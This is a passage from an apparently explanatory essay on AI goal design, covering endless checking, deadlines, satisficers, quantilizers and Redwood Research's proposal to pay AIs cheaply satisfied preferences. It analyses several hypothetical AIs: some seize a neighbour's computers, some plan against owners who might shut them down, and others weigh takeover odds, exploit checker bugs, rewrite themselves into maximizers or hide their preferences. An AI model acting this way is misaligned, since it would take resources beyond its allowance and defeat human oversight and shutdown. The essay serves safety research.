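| 1 in 1 billion | 9 | 1 in 512 million |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 19 | 1 in 524 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 trillion | 29 | 1 in 537 trillion |
| Nothing | No limit | Approaches zero |

If each check set back the agent's other goals a thousandth as much, the agent would run only about ten more checks before stopping, but if checking didn't set them back at all, it would never stop. The argument about endless checking therefore depends heavily on whether the agent cares about anything else, even slightly.

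The number of checks can be a misleading measure of the resources they use, because the ninth might need far more computers than the first. If the AI gave no weight to what it destroyed by building them, the table would leave out that destruction, even for a check that used up a continent. An agent can therefore do enormous damage even if it stops early by its own standards.

People usually stop checking because they have other things to do. Someone who has locked the front door may go back once to make sure, but going back again would make them late for work. An AI with several finite goals would face similar choices if its resources were scarce. Suppose it wants a designer suit, a handbag and a watch. Any of them could be counterfeit, and time spent examining the watch would leave less for the suit. But an AI with plenty of computers could examine all three at once, and more finite goals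 would give it more to check.

If one of the AI's other goals is unbounded, the checking soon ends. An AI that values one million red paperclips and, very slightly, every blue paperclip beyond that will stop checking the red ones when it can gain more by making blue ones. It will still want as many resources as it can get, but it will use them to make blue paperclips instead of checking red ones.

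Developers could instead penalize the AI for using energy or computation. This would give it a stopping point if the penalty covered everything it used, including computers it borrowed or persuaded others to run. It may be harder to give the AI a general aim of leaving the world undisturbed. Yudkowsky warns that an AI told to keep its side effects low might try as hard as possible to reduce them to zero, which would give it another goal it never quite finishes.

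### What checking puts at risk

Suppose the AI must have exactly one million paperclips in a warehouse when an inspector counts them at the end of the month. It thinks there is a 1 in 1,000,000 chance that it will fail, and it could run a check that finds half of the possible faults in time to repair them. To run the check, it would have to take over a neighbouring company's computers. There is a 1 in 100,000 chance that the company would find out, switch off the AI and clear the warehouse.

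The check would raise the chance of success by 0.0000005, but the risk of interference would lower it by 0.00001, 20 times as much. Even a perfect check would gain only a tenth of what the AI stood to lose, so the AI should leave the computers alone. If it had idle computers of its own and could use them without risk or any other downside, the check would be worth making.

This result depends on whether the goal requires its outcome to last. Suppose the AI only has to *make* exactly one million paperclips, and it doesn't matter what happens to them afterwards. If it has already succeeded, nobody can undo that by clearing the warehouse. Interference could only stop the AI from fixing a mistake, and it probably hasn't made one.

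| Goal | What interference would take away | Expected loss from a 1 in 100,000 risk | Gain from the check | Worth making? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make exactly one million paperclips at some time | The chance to repair a possible mistake | At most 0.00000000001 | 0.0000005 | Yes |
| Have exactly one million at the inspection | The paperclips | 0.00001 | 0.0000005 | No |
| Make exactly one million in each of the next 100 years, with a utility of 1 for each year | 100 years of production | 0.001 | 0.0000005 | No |

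Risk therefore does little to deter an AI that has finished its work, because it has almost nothing left to lose. Bostrom's AI is in this position after making its millionth paperclip. It might refuse to take over the neighbour's computers while it is still making paperclips, then take them over once it has finished.

Risk also deters an AI less as the AI becomes more powerful. If the chance of successful interference were 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 100,000, the AI with the inspection would have reason to make nine checks instead of none.

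Developers might be able to give an AI something to lose. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes giving AIs whatever they want that takes few resources to provide, as long as nobody catches them undermining human control. If an AI wants a high score for its work, for example, the developer would give it a nearly perfect score after each task, with a small bonus for doing well.

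If the AI has no other unintended preferences, it should attempt a takeover only when its chance of success exceeds

the share of its best outcome that the developer provides × the probability that the developer keeps the promise

If the developer offers 99% of what the AI could hope for, and the AI is 95% sure of receiving it, the AI needs a chance of success above 94%. If it is only 50% sure, a chance of about 50% is enough.

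Paying an AI after each task works better than giving it everything at the start, because the AI always has another payment to lose. Redwood Research doesn't expect this to restrain an AI that is vastly more powerful than humanity. The AI might also have more ambitious preferences that it doesn't reveal, and paying it could leave it freer to pursue them. The proposal is meant to reduce the temptation while an AI can still fail.

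### Deadlines and repeated quotas

Gallow describes an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. This goal seems to give the AI no reason to seek extra resources, because stopping first to improve its mind or build new technology would delay the milk.

That is a good reason not to gather resources before the delivery, but it doesn't apply afterwards. Once the milk is on the table, the AI can't deliver it any sooner. If it sees a one-in-a-million chance that it brought the wrong carton, it has a reason to check, because "as soon as possible" makes a late delivery less valuable but not worthless. If that value halves every hour, a check that would find half of the faults gains 0.0000005 immediately after the delivery and about 0.00000000000003 a day later. Even a small drawback to checking would soon outweigh the gain, but an AI for which checking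 had no drawbacks could continue.

If an AI is told to deliver the milk within ten minutes, then after ten minutes it has either succeeded or failed, and no later delivery can change that. It may still be unsure which, but it can no longer fix a mistake, so the gross gain from checking is zero. The same is true after midnight if the AI was told to make one million paperclips today.

A deadline removes an AI's reason to check its work afterwards, but it has to be close to be of much use. An AI with 50 years to make its paperclips could spend most of that time checking them. A deadline also doesn't limit how many resources the AI can use before it arrives. And if the AI cares about nothing after the deadline, it has no reason to avoid actions that would provoke people once the deadline has passed.

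The AI may also doubt that the deadline has passed, since its clock could be fast and there could still be time for a repair. If the chance of this is one in a billion, and the chance that the paperclips need a repair is one in a million, continuing to check is worth at most one part in a thousand trillion of the goal's full value. An AI that loses nothing by checking would still do it. Designers could avoid the problem by defining the deadline by the AI's own clock, but the AI might then have a reason to slow the clock down.

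A quota that repeats every year gives an AI another reason not to check excessively. An AI that has to make ten million paperclips every year can't improve last year's total, and it needs its factory again next year. Turning the planet into computers might make it slightly surer of this year's count, but it could also provoke people to shut the factory down or cause a disaster that stopped production. After thousands of recounts, either is much more likely than an undetected mistake. In the last row of the table above, the loss from the risk of interference is 2,000 times the gain from the check.

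The yearly quota discourages endless recounting, but it can also encourage the AI to stop its owners from switching it off. Suppose the AI receives one unit of utility for every year in which it meets its quota, and expects to do so for 100 years. If there is a 1% chance that its owners will close the factory during that time, on average halfway through, the AI's expected loss is half a unit. A plan that removed this threat but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending production immediately would reduce the expected loss to a tenth of a unit, so the AI would prefer the plan.

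A short planning horizon avoids much of this. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, suggests that short horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil would make long-term investment in infrastructure less valuable. Cohen and colleagues discuss short-sighted agents, under the name *myopia*, as one way to prevent an AI from seizing control of its reward, though they have concerns about it. An AI that considers only the next ten minutes can't gain from a fortress that takes a year to build. But it also couldn't plan a bridge or a clinical trial unless people divided the work into short tasks and checked the results themselves.

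### Results that are cheap to check

An agent can check the results of some tasks quickly and almost conclusively. For example, it takes some searching to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but only a few seconds to check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. After that check, the agent can doubt the answer only by doubting its own arithmetic.

Formal proofs allow the same kind of checking for much harder problems. Mathematicians can write a proof in a language such as Lean, and a program then checks every step against fixed rules. Finding the proof may take years or an enormous amount of computation, but checking it usually takes much less.

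*Superintelligence 12* lists among Bostrom's examples the "Riemann hypothesis catastrophe", in which an AI that has to settle a famous conjecture about prime numbers turns the solar system into computers to work on it. Such an AI might want vast resources while still looking for a proof, because it couldn't know how much computation it would need. Once a program had verified its proof, the AI would have much less reason to continue.

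Some doubt would remain, because the computer might have made an error, the checking program might contain a bug, or the formal statement might not mean what the mathematicians intended. Running the same program on another machine would help with computer errors but not with the other two problems. For those, the AI would need an independently written checker and a person to read the statement. The statement is usually much shorter than the proof, so reading it may take little time.

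Better checks shorten the process because each one removes more doubt. Suppose the AI again begins with a one-in-a-million doubt, and each check uses resources worth one trillionth of the value of success. The AI should run 19 checks if each finds half of the remaining faults, but only one if a check misses just one fault in a million, and about the same doubt remains in both cases. If checking used no resources, the AI would still gain something from another check, even with the better kind.

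The designers could remove this last doubt by making the checker's verdict the goal. An AI that only has to produce a file that a particular program accepts has succeeded as soon as the program accepts it, even if the program has a bug. But if there is a bug, the AI can exploit it instead of proving the theorem, much as the agent with the camera learned that it could get its reward from a piece of paper. The more closely the goal matches something the agent can verify, the more important it is that the verification measures what people want.

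Many finite goals have no conclusive check that takes little computation. An AI that has to find the shortest route through 10,000 cities may find it on the first day and still have reason to keep searching, because it can't be sure the route is the shortest until it has ruled out all the others. If it only had to find a delivery route shorter than 1,000 kilometres, it could confirm that it had succeeded by adding up the distances, and then stop.

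## Does settling for "good enough" end the demand for computation?

Settling for a delivery route under 1,000 kilometres, instead of insisting on the shortest one, follows a general rule for ending a search. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon suggested in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* that people usually look for an option that is good enough. They decide what counts as satisfactory, examine options one after another, and take the first that qualifies. Simon soon named this *satisficing*, from "satisfy" and "suffice". An agent that satisfices is a *satisficer*, while a *maximizer* looks for the best option.

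In Simon's example, a person selling a house regards any price above $15,000 as satisfactory. Treating $16,000 and $25,000 alike can be reasonable because offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse $16,000 without knowing whether a higher offer will follow.

Satisficing can save a great deal of computation. In the middle of a chess game, there are about 10^24 legal sequences of the next 16 moves. When Simon looked for a clearly winning move instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100 sequences in each of two positions. Once a player has found such a move, more information cannot improve the choice.

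### Searching for the top 1%

Suppose a firm generates designs at random, wants one in the top 1% of all possible designs, and can recognise it. The firm needs 100 draws on average. Half the time it succeeds within 69, but about once in 100 searches it needs more than 458. If a design in the top 1% is worth $1,000 and any other is worth nothing, each draw is worth $10 on average until the firm succeeds. The value of another draw then drops to zero in one step rather than diminishing gradually. The firm should keep drawing until it succeeds if each draw costs $8, but it should never start if each costs $12.

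A maximizer that pays for each draw also accepts the first design above some level. Suppose the designs' values are spread evenly between $0 and $10,000, each draw costs 50 cents, and the firm wants to maximize the value of its design minus the cost of searching. It should stop when another draw would improve on its best design by less than 50 cents on average. That happens once it finds a design worth at least $9,900, which is again the top 1%.

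| Price per draw | What a maximizer should accept | Average number of draws | Maximizer's value after costs | Value after costs if the firm always insists on the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | Top 10% | 10 | $9,000 | $4,950 |
| 50 cents | Top 1% | 100 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Half a cent | Top 0.1% | 1,000 | $9,990 | $9,949.50 |

Each time the price of computation falls a hundredfold, the maximizer computes ten times as much. A satisficer with a fixed threshold makes about 100 draws at any price, so cheaper computation doesn't increase its demand. It searches far too long when draws are expensive, but loses little by stopping early when they are cheap.

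Simon also showed how the seller could choose a level rationally, by setting it equal to what the seller can expect by waiting. Suppose one offer arrives each day, anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000 with equal probability, and the seller must sell within three days. On the last day the seller has to take whatever comes, which is $15,000 on average, so on the second day the seller should accept anything above $15,000. A seller who rejects the first day's offer can expect $16,250 over the remaining two days, so that is the right level for the first day.

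To calculate this, the seller must know how likely each future offer is. Simon thought that most sellers would instead start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust. In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) surveyed more than 60 years of research on such rules. They found that satisficing usually does worse than optimizing when the agent knows the probabilities, but can be highly effective when it doesn't.

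### When nothing is good enough

Simon expected a person's aspiration level to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. A rising level sustains the demand for computation. For example, if the firm finds a design in the top 1% after only 20 draws and asks for the top 0.5% next time, it will need 200 draws on average. A falling level ensures that the search eventually ends.

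Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, studied what happens when the level is out of reach and doesn't fall. Their agent chooses again and again among options that each succeed with an unknown probability. It gives each option a score of

share of past trials × (average success rate − level)

and picks the option with the highest score. Suppose option A has succeeded in 70% of its 90 trials, and option B in 50% of its 10. If the level is 60%, A scores 0.09 and B scores −0.01, so the agent stays with A. If the level is 100%, A scores −0.27 and B scores −0.05, so the agent goes back to B, although B has done worse. The agent never settles, because neither option can reach the level. If the success rates stay the same, it will end up using B 37.5% of the time and succeeding in 62.5% of its trials instead of 70%.

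Shinriki and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of an agent choosing among eight options. When they fixed its standard for "good enough" at 100%, its losses grew in proportion to the number of trials. A version that lowered its standard in response to the results lost less. An agent that looks for a "good enough" option can therefore search forever if its designers set an impossible standard.

### Different agents with the same name

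The house seller can see whether an offer reaches the level. An AI usually has to choose a plan without certainty that it will work, so its designers must decide what the level applies to. The table shows four possibilities, assuming computation is free and has no side effects.

| Design | What the agent chooses | When more computation becomes worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Level on outcomes the agent can inspect | The first option that reaches the level | When it finds one |
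| Maximizer with bounded utility | The plan with the highest expected utility | When nothing could make the highest utility more likely |
| Level on expected utility or on the probability of success | Any plan that reaches the level | When it has such a plan |
| Doubly bounded satisficer | Any plan whose expected utility lies between two limits | When it has such a plan; more information may even be harmful |

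The AI in the previous section that had to paint one car pink was a maximizer with bounded utility, so it could always benefit from more certainty unless checking had a downside. If its plan had a 96% chance of success, a computation that raised this to 99% would be worth 3% of the full value of success.

The designers could instead let the AI accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. If its best plan so far had a 93% chance, it would still have a use for more computation, but at 96% it would have none, even if the computation were free. The bounded maximizer and this satisficer both aim for only one pink car, but their demand for computation differs because the satisficer also has a limit on how sure it needs to be.

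Setting a threshold for expected utility can have a similar effect. Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, describes an agent that values each paperclip equally and wants an expected total of nine. Once it is 90% sure that it has built ten, it is satisfied and stops building and recounting them.

However, an agent can reach a level of expected utility in unintended ways. One comment on Armstrong's post describes a gamble with a 1 in 10^100 chance of producing 10^101 paperclips. The expected total is ten, so the satisficer could take the gamble and stop, although it would almost certainly get nothing. A maximizer whose utility stops rising at nine paperclips would refuse the gamble if it could simply make nine. A satisficer that needed a 95% chance of nine paperclips would also refuse it.

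The designers must also decide whether the agent has to stay above its level. If the pink-car AI only needs a 95% chance when it chooses its plan, it can ignore later evidence that lowers the chance. If it must never let its estimate fall below 95%, it has a reason to avoid such evidence. Another comment on Armstrong's post points out that this kind of agent might blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the level, because its estimate could then never fall.

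### How much confidence is enough?

Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, studied an agent that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. The agent has a level for the reward and a separate level for its confidence that an option reaches it. If it accepts a probability δ (delta) of being wrong, the number of samples it needs grows in proportion to

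log(1/δ) / ε²

where ε (epsilon) is the difference in reward that it must be able to detect. Lowering δ from 5% to one in a million multiplies the number of samples by about 4.6. Halving ε multiplies it by four. But if δ is zero, no finite number is enough, so an agent that insists on certainty never stops exploring.

*Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2024) gives a method for an agent that settles for "good enough". The method keeps the agent's expected total shortfall below a fixed amount, however many choices it makes, as long as some option exceeds the required level. The agent keeps using an option that looks good enough and returns to searching only if the evidence for that option weakens. It never becomes certain, but it doesn't have to keep trying alternatives, because a second good option would be of no use to it. This result contradicts the earlier conclusion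 by Reverdy and colleagues that such an agent must keep trying options below its level, so that its total loss grows with the logarithm of the number of choices.

For example, a cloud service operator may need a configuration that answers 99% of requests in time. If the best configuration achieves 99.9%, the operator can soon settle on a good one. If the best achieves only 99.01%, the guaranteed limit on the total shortfall is much higher. If none reaches 99%, the guarantee no longer applies, and the operator's total loss compared with the best configuration may grow indefinitely, though the average loss per choice shrinks.

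### An upper limit as well as a lower one

A *doubly bounded satisficer* tries to keep its expected utility between a lower and an upper limit. In *Not all non maximisers become maximisers*, Armstrong (2017) gives the example of an agent that will see two random numbers between 0 and 1, choose one, and receive that much utility.

If the agent's target is very close to 1/2, it can choose at random without comparing the numbers. If the target is very close to 2/3, it must nearly always choose the larger number, as a maximizer would. For a target of about 0.52, it could choose the larger number when both are above 1/2 and otherwise choose at random. (Armstrong gives the average for this policy as 19/48, but the correct value is 25/48.) How much the agent needs to compute therefore depends on the target its designers set.

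An agent that wants its expected utility to fall within a range may prefer not to learn what its options are worth. Suppose the range is 0.45 to 0.55 and the agent has two options. Before it learns their utilities, choosing at random gives an expected utility of exactly 0.5. If it then learns that they are 0.8 and 0.9, either choice puts it above the range. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the agent isn't maximizing expected utility. Armstrong notes that if the agent can modify itself before it learns the utilities, it can make itself ignore them, so the information does no harm.

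*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) extends the idea to agents that keep the expected totals of several measures within a target region. A delivery robot might aim for an average trip of 20 to 30 minutes and moderate energy use, without combining the two into a single score. It can then use other criteria, such as safety, to choose among the plans that meet both targets.

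### Picking at random from the best

An agent that settles for a good enough plan may still choose an extreme one. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer* to make this unlikely. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes how a quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take in its place, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top portion, such as the top 1%.

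A quantilizer that uses the top 1% is at most 100 times as likely as the base distribution to pick any given action. If one in a million of the actions people would take is disastrous, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking a disastrous one. A maximizer would pick a disastrous action every time if one scored highest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. It also raises the question of where a trustworthy base distribution would come from.

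More computation helps a quantilizer only up to a limit. Suppose the quality of plans in the base distribution is normally distributed. If a quantilizer draws 1,000 plans and picks one of the best ten at random, its choice averages about 2.65 standard deviations better than a typical plan. With unlimited draws, picking at random from the top 1% would raise that average only to 2.67. A maximizer that takes the best of 1,000 plans averages about 3.2 standard deviations better than a typical plan, and with a million draws it averages about 4.9.

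Quantilizing mainly limits how unusual the chosen plan can be. The quantilizer still needs to judge how good the plans are, which can take a lot of computation. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient method for decisions made over many steps and concludes that quantilizing is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimization. We shouldn't expect it to be much easier either, since a quantilizer that picks from a small enough top fraction of plans is a maximizer.

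Even that limit weakens over a series of choices. An agent that makes ten choices in a row, each from the top 10%, can be up to ten billion times as likely to follow a particular sequence as one that samples from the base distribution. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers in three computer games where the program's score only roughly matched what the designer wanted. For example, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but the score rewarded leaning forwards. A program that maximized the score made the robot fall over. A quantilizer that copied the top 1% of human demonstrations did much better, and also beat a program that copied all of them.

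The quantilizers did better than the maximizer in all three games, but somewhat worse than plain imitation in two of them. Carey also showed that quantilizing gives the best theoretical guarantee if there is a limit on how far the score can underrate an action, but can lose that advantage if there is no limit.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that developers are unlikely to find satisficers or quantilizers worthwhile, because these designs would lose too much performance for the safety they add. Both restrict an AI's planning in every task, including tasks where the best plan is harmless.

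### Why a satisficer might build a maximizer

A satisficing rule permits an agent to stop, but doesn't require it to. An AI that needs a 95% chance of painting a car pink could paint the car and stop. It could also take over a power station and become 99.9999% sure, because that plan meets the 95% threshold too. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, describes a similar indifference in a traveller who wants a hotel room for no more than $150. A strict satisficer would find rooms at $149, $100 and $1 equally acceptable.

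One plan that reaches the level is to build a maximizer or become one. Armstrong argues that this may often be the easiest plan. In general,

expected U if the agent maximizes U ≥ expected U if the agent satisfices U

because a maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes a worse one. Suppose a satisficer has found a complicated plan that reaches its level. A maximizer could carry out the same plan or find a better one, so turning into a maximizer would also reach the level. If the agent can rewrite itself easily, that may take less work than carrying out the plan. The inequality can fail if others punish the agent for being a maximizer.

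A satisficer can sometimes reach its target only by changing itself. A commenter called BruceyB imagines a satisficer, Sally, who wants an expected nine paperclips and enters a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she can accept an offer of nine or refuse it and get ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, so she expects 8.5, which is below her target. A maximizer would take the ten and average nine. Sally therefore has a reason to turn herself into a maximizer before the toss.

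In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a very lazy person may seem safe to have around, but would have a reason to create a hard-working servant if that were easy, because the servant could do everything from then on. A shorter version, *Can we just make it lazy?*, adds that a lazy AI might even cure its own laziness if doing so took little enough effort.

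They also point out that people who seem to lack ambition may only lack power. Someone who claims to have no great plans might still accept a reliable genie's offer to wipe out malaria. As an AI becomes more capable, it can achieve much more with the same small effort, so an aversion to effort restrains it less.

If a satisficer creates a maximizer, the satisficer's threshold no longer limits the demand for computation. The satisficer might need only 95% confidence that one car is pink, but the maximizer might keep looking for ways to improve on 99.9999%.

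### Replies to the objection

Armstrong's inequality shows that becoming a maximizer is often acceptable to a satisficer, but not that the satisficer prefers it. A satisficer whose current plan already reaches the required level has no reason to change. Whether it changes anyway depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans.

Even so, indifference is a weak safeguard for an agent that makes many decisions. Suppose one in every 1,000 acceptable plans creates a maximizer, and the satisficer picks among them at random. The chance that it creates at least one is 0.1% for a single job and 63% over 1,000 jobs. The maximizer would probably not turn itself back into a satisficer, since that could lower its expected utility.

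Sally could solve her difficulty more simply by choosing a complete strategy before the toss, such as refusing the nine paperclips and taking the ten, and then sticking to it. This strategy reaches her level without any rewriting. A maximizer would do the same in this game, but if several strategies reached the level, Sally could still choose among them in her usual way.

Another reply is to penalize effort. Like the penalty on computation in the previous section, this works only if it covers everything the AI uses, including the work of anything it creates. Suppose an AI could spend ten hours finishing a job itself, four hours writing a simple program to do it, or one hour starting a maximizer. If the penalty counted only the AI's own hours, the AI would start the maximizer. If it also counted all the computation its creations would ever use, the maximizer would probably be the worst of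 the three options.

A doubly bounded satisficer, which aims to keep its expected utility between a lower and an upper limit, generally won't turn itself into a maximizer of its utility function U, because that could push its expected utility above the upper limit. However, Armstrong notes that if it faces no uncertainty, it could turn itself into a maximizer of a different function, which equals 1 when U is between the limits and 0 otherwise. If that maximizer later became uncertain about U, it could keep checking endlessly, like the AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips.

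A quantilizer is unlikely to build a maximizer if people in its position rarely would, however well the maximizer would perform. This is MIRI's main answer to the objection. But that answer depends on the base distribution. If the designers based it on the behaviour of engineers who build powerful AI systems, building a maximizer might not be unusual.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers could train an AI to stay lazy. They expect that penalizing it for persisting too long or doing more than a task required would produce only a superficial fix. They think it is simpler for a mind to push towards a goal than to push a little, avoid pushing too hard, and avoid building anything else that pushes harder. This is a prediction about superintelligent AI that experiments on today's systems can't settle. The problem is more serious for training than for a design like the quantilizer, where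 the restriction is part of the rule for choosing actions.

### Giving an AI most of what it wants

Developers could also leave an AI's preferences unchanged and satisfy the ones that take few resources. For example, Redwood Research has proposed giving an AI that wants high scores nearly full marks for every task, plus a small bonus for good work.

This AI could still be a maximizer, but it would have little left to gain. Suppose its score runs from 0 to 1, and a computation would raise its chance of full marks from 80% to 90%. If the whole score depends on the quality of the work, the computation raises the AI's expected score by 0.1. If the AI receives 0.99 regardless and only the last 0.01 depends on quality, the same computation adds 0.001. The AI would then stop if the effort subtracted even 0.002 from its score.

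Redwood Research hopes that such an AI would have less reason to cheat for a higher score and could focus on being helpful. It compares the AI's wish for a high score to hunger, which makes people more likely to steal when they have no honest way to eat. But satisfying this wish might also make the AI give up too soon, such as when its code fails the tests for the tenth time. Developers could test for this and try to correct it with more training, but that training might teach the AI to want more than they can easily provide.

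In theory, an AI that wanted only a high score and had no aversion to effort would work as hard for a tiny bonus as for a large one. Redwood Research suggests that if a real AI worked less hard for the tiny bonus, this would be some evidence that it didn't pursue its score ruthlessly enough to take over for the sake of a higher one.

To find out how much to pay, developers could offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and a 99% chance of whatever inexpensive thing it wants most. If the AI is indifferent, it values the payment about 99% as much as getting that thing for certain. Developers would repeat this for different tasks and keep every promise, even in experiments.

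Honest answers may be hard to get. An AI might doubt that the developers will pay, or hide a preference because it expects them to disapprove. When the proposal's author tried the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. The author gave $65 to charity as a result, but couldn't tell whether the model had no such preferences or was reluctant to reveal them.

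Some preferences also don't fit the procedure. If an AI wants its developers to store it permanently, they can't offer this separately for each task, because they will either store it or not. They would have to rely on the AI's stated wishes or its answers to hypothetical questions. And if the AI wants a high score only as a means to long-term power, getting one won't satisfy it.
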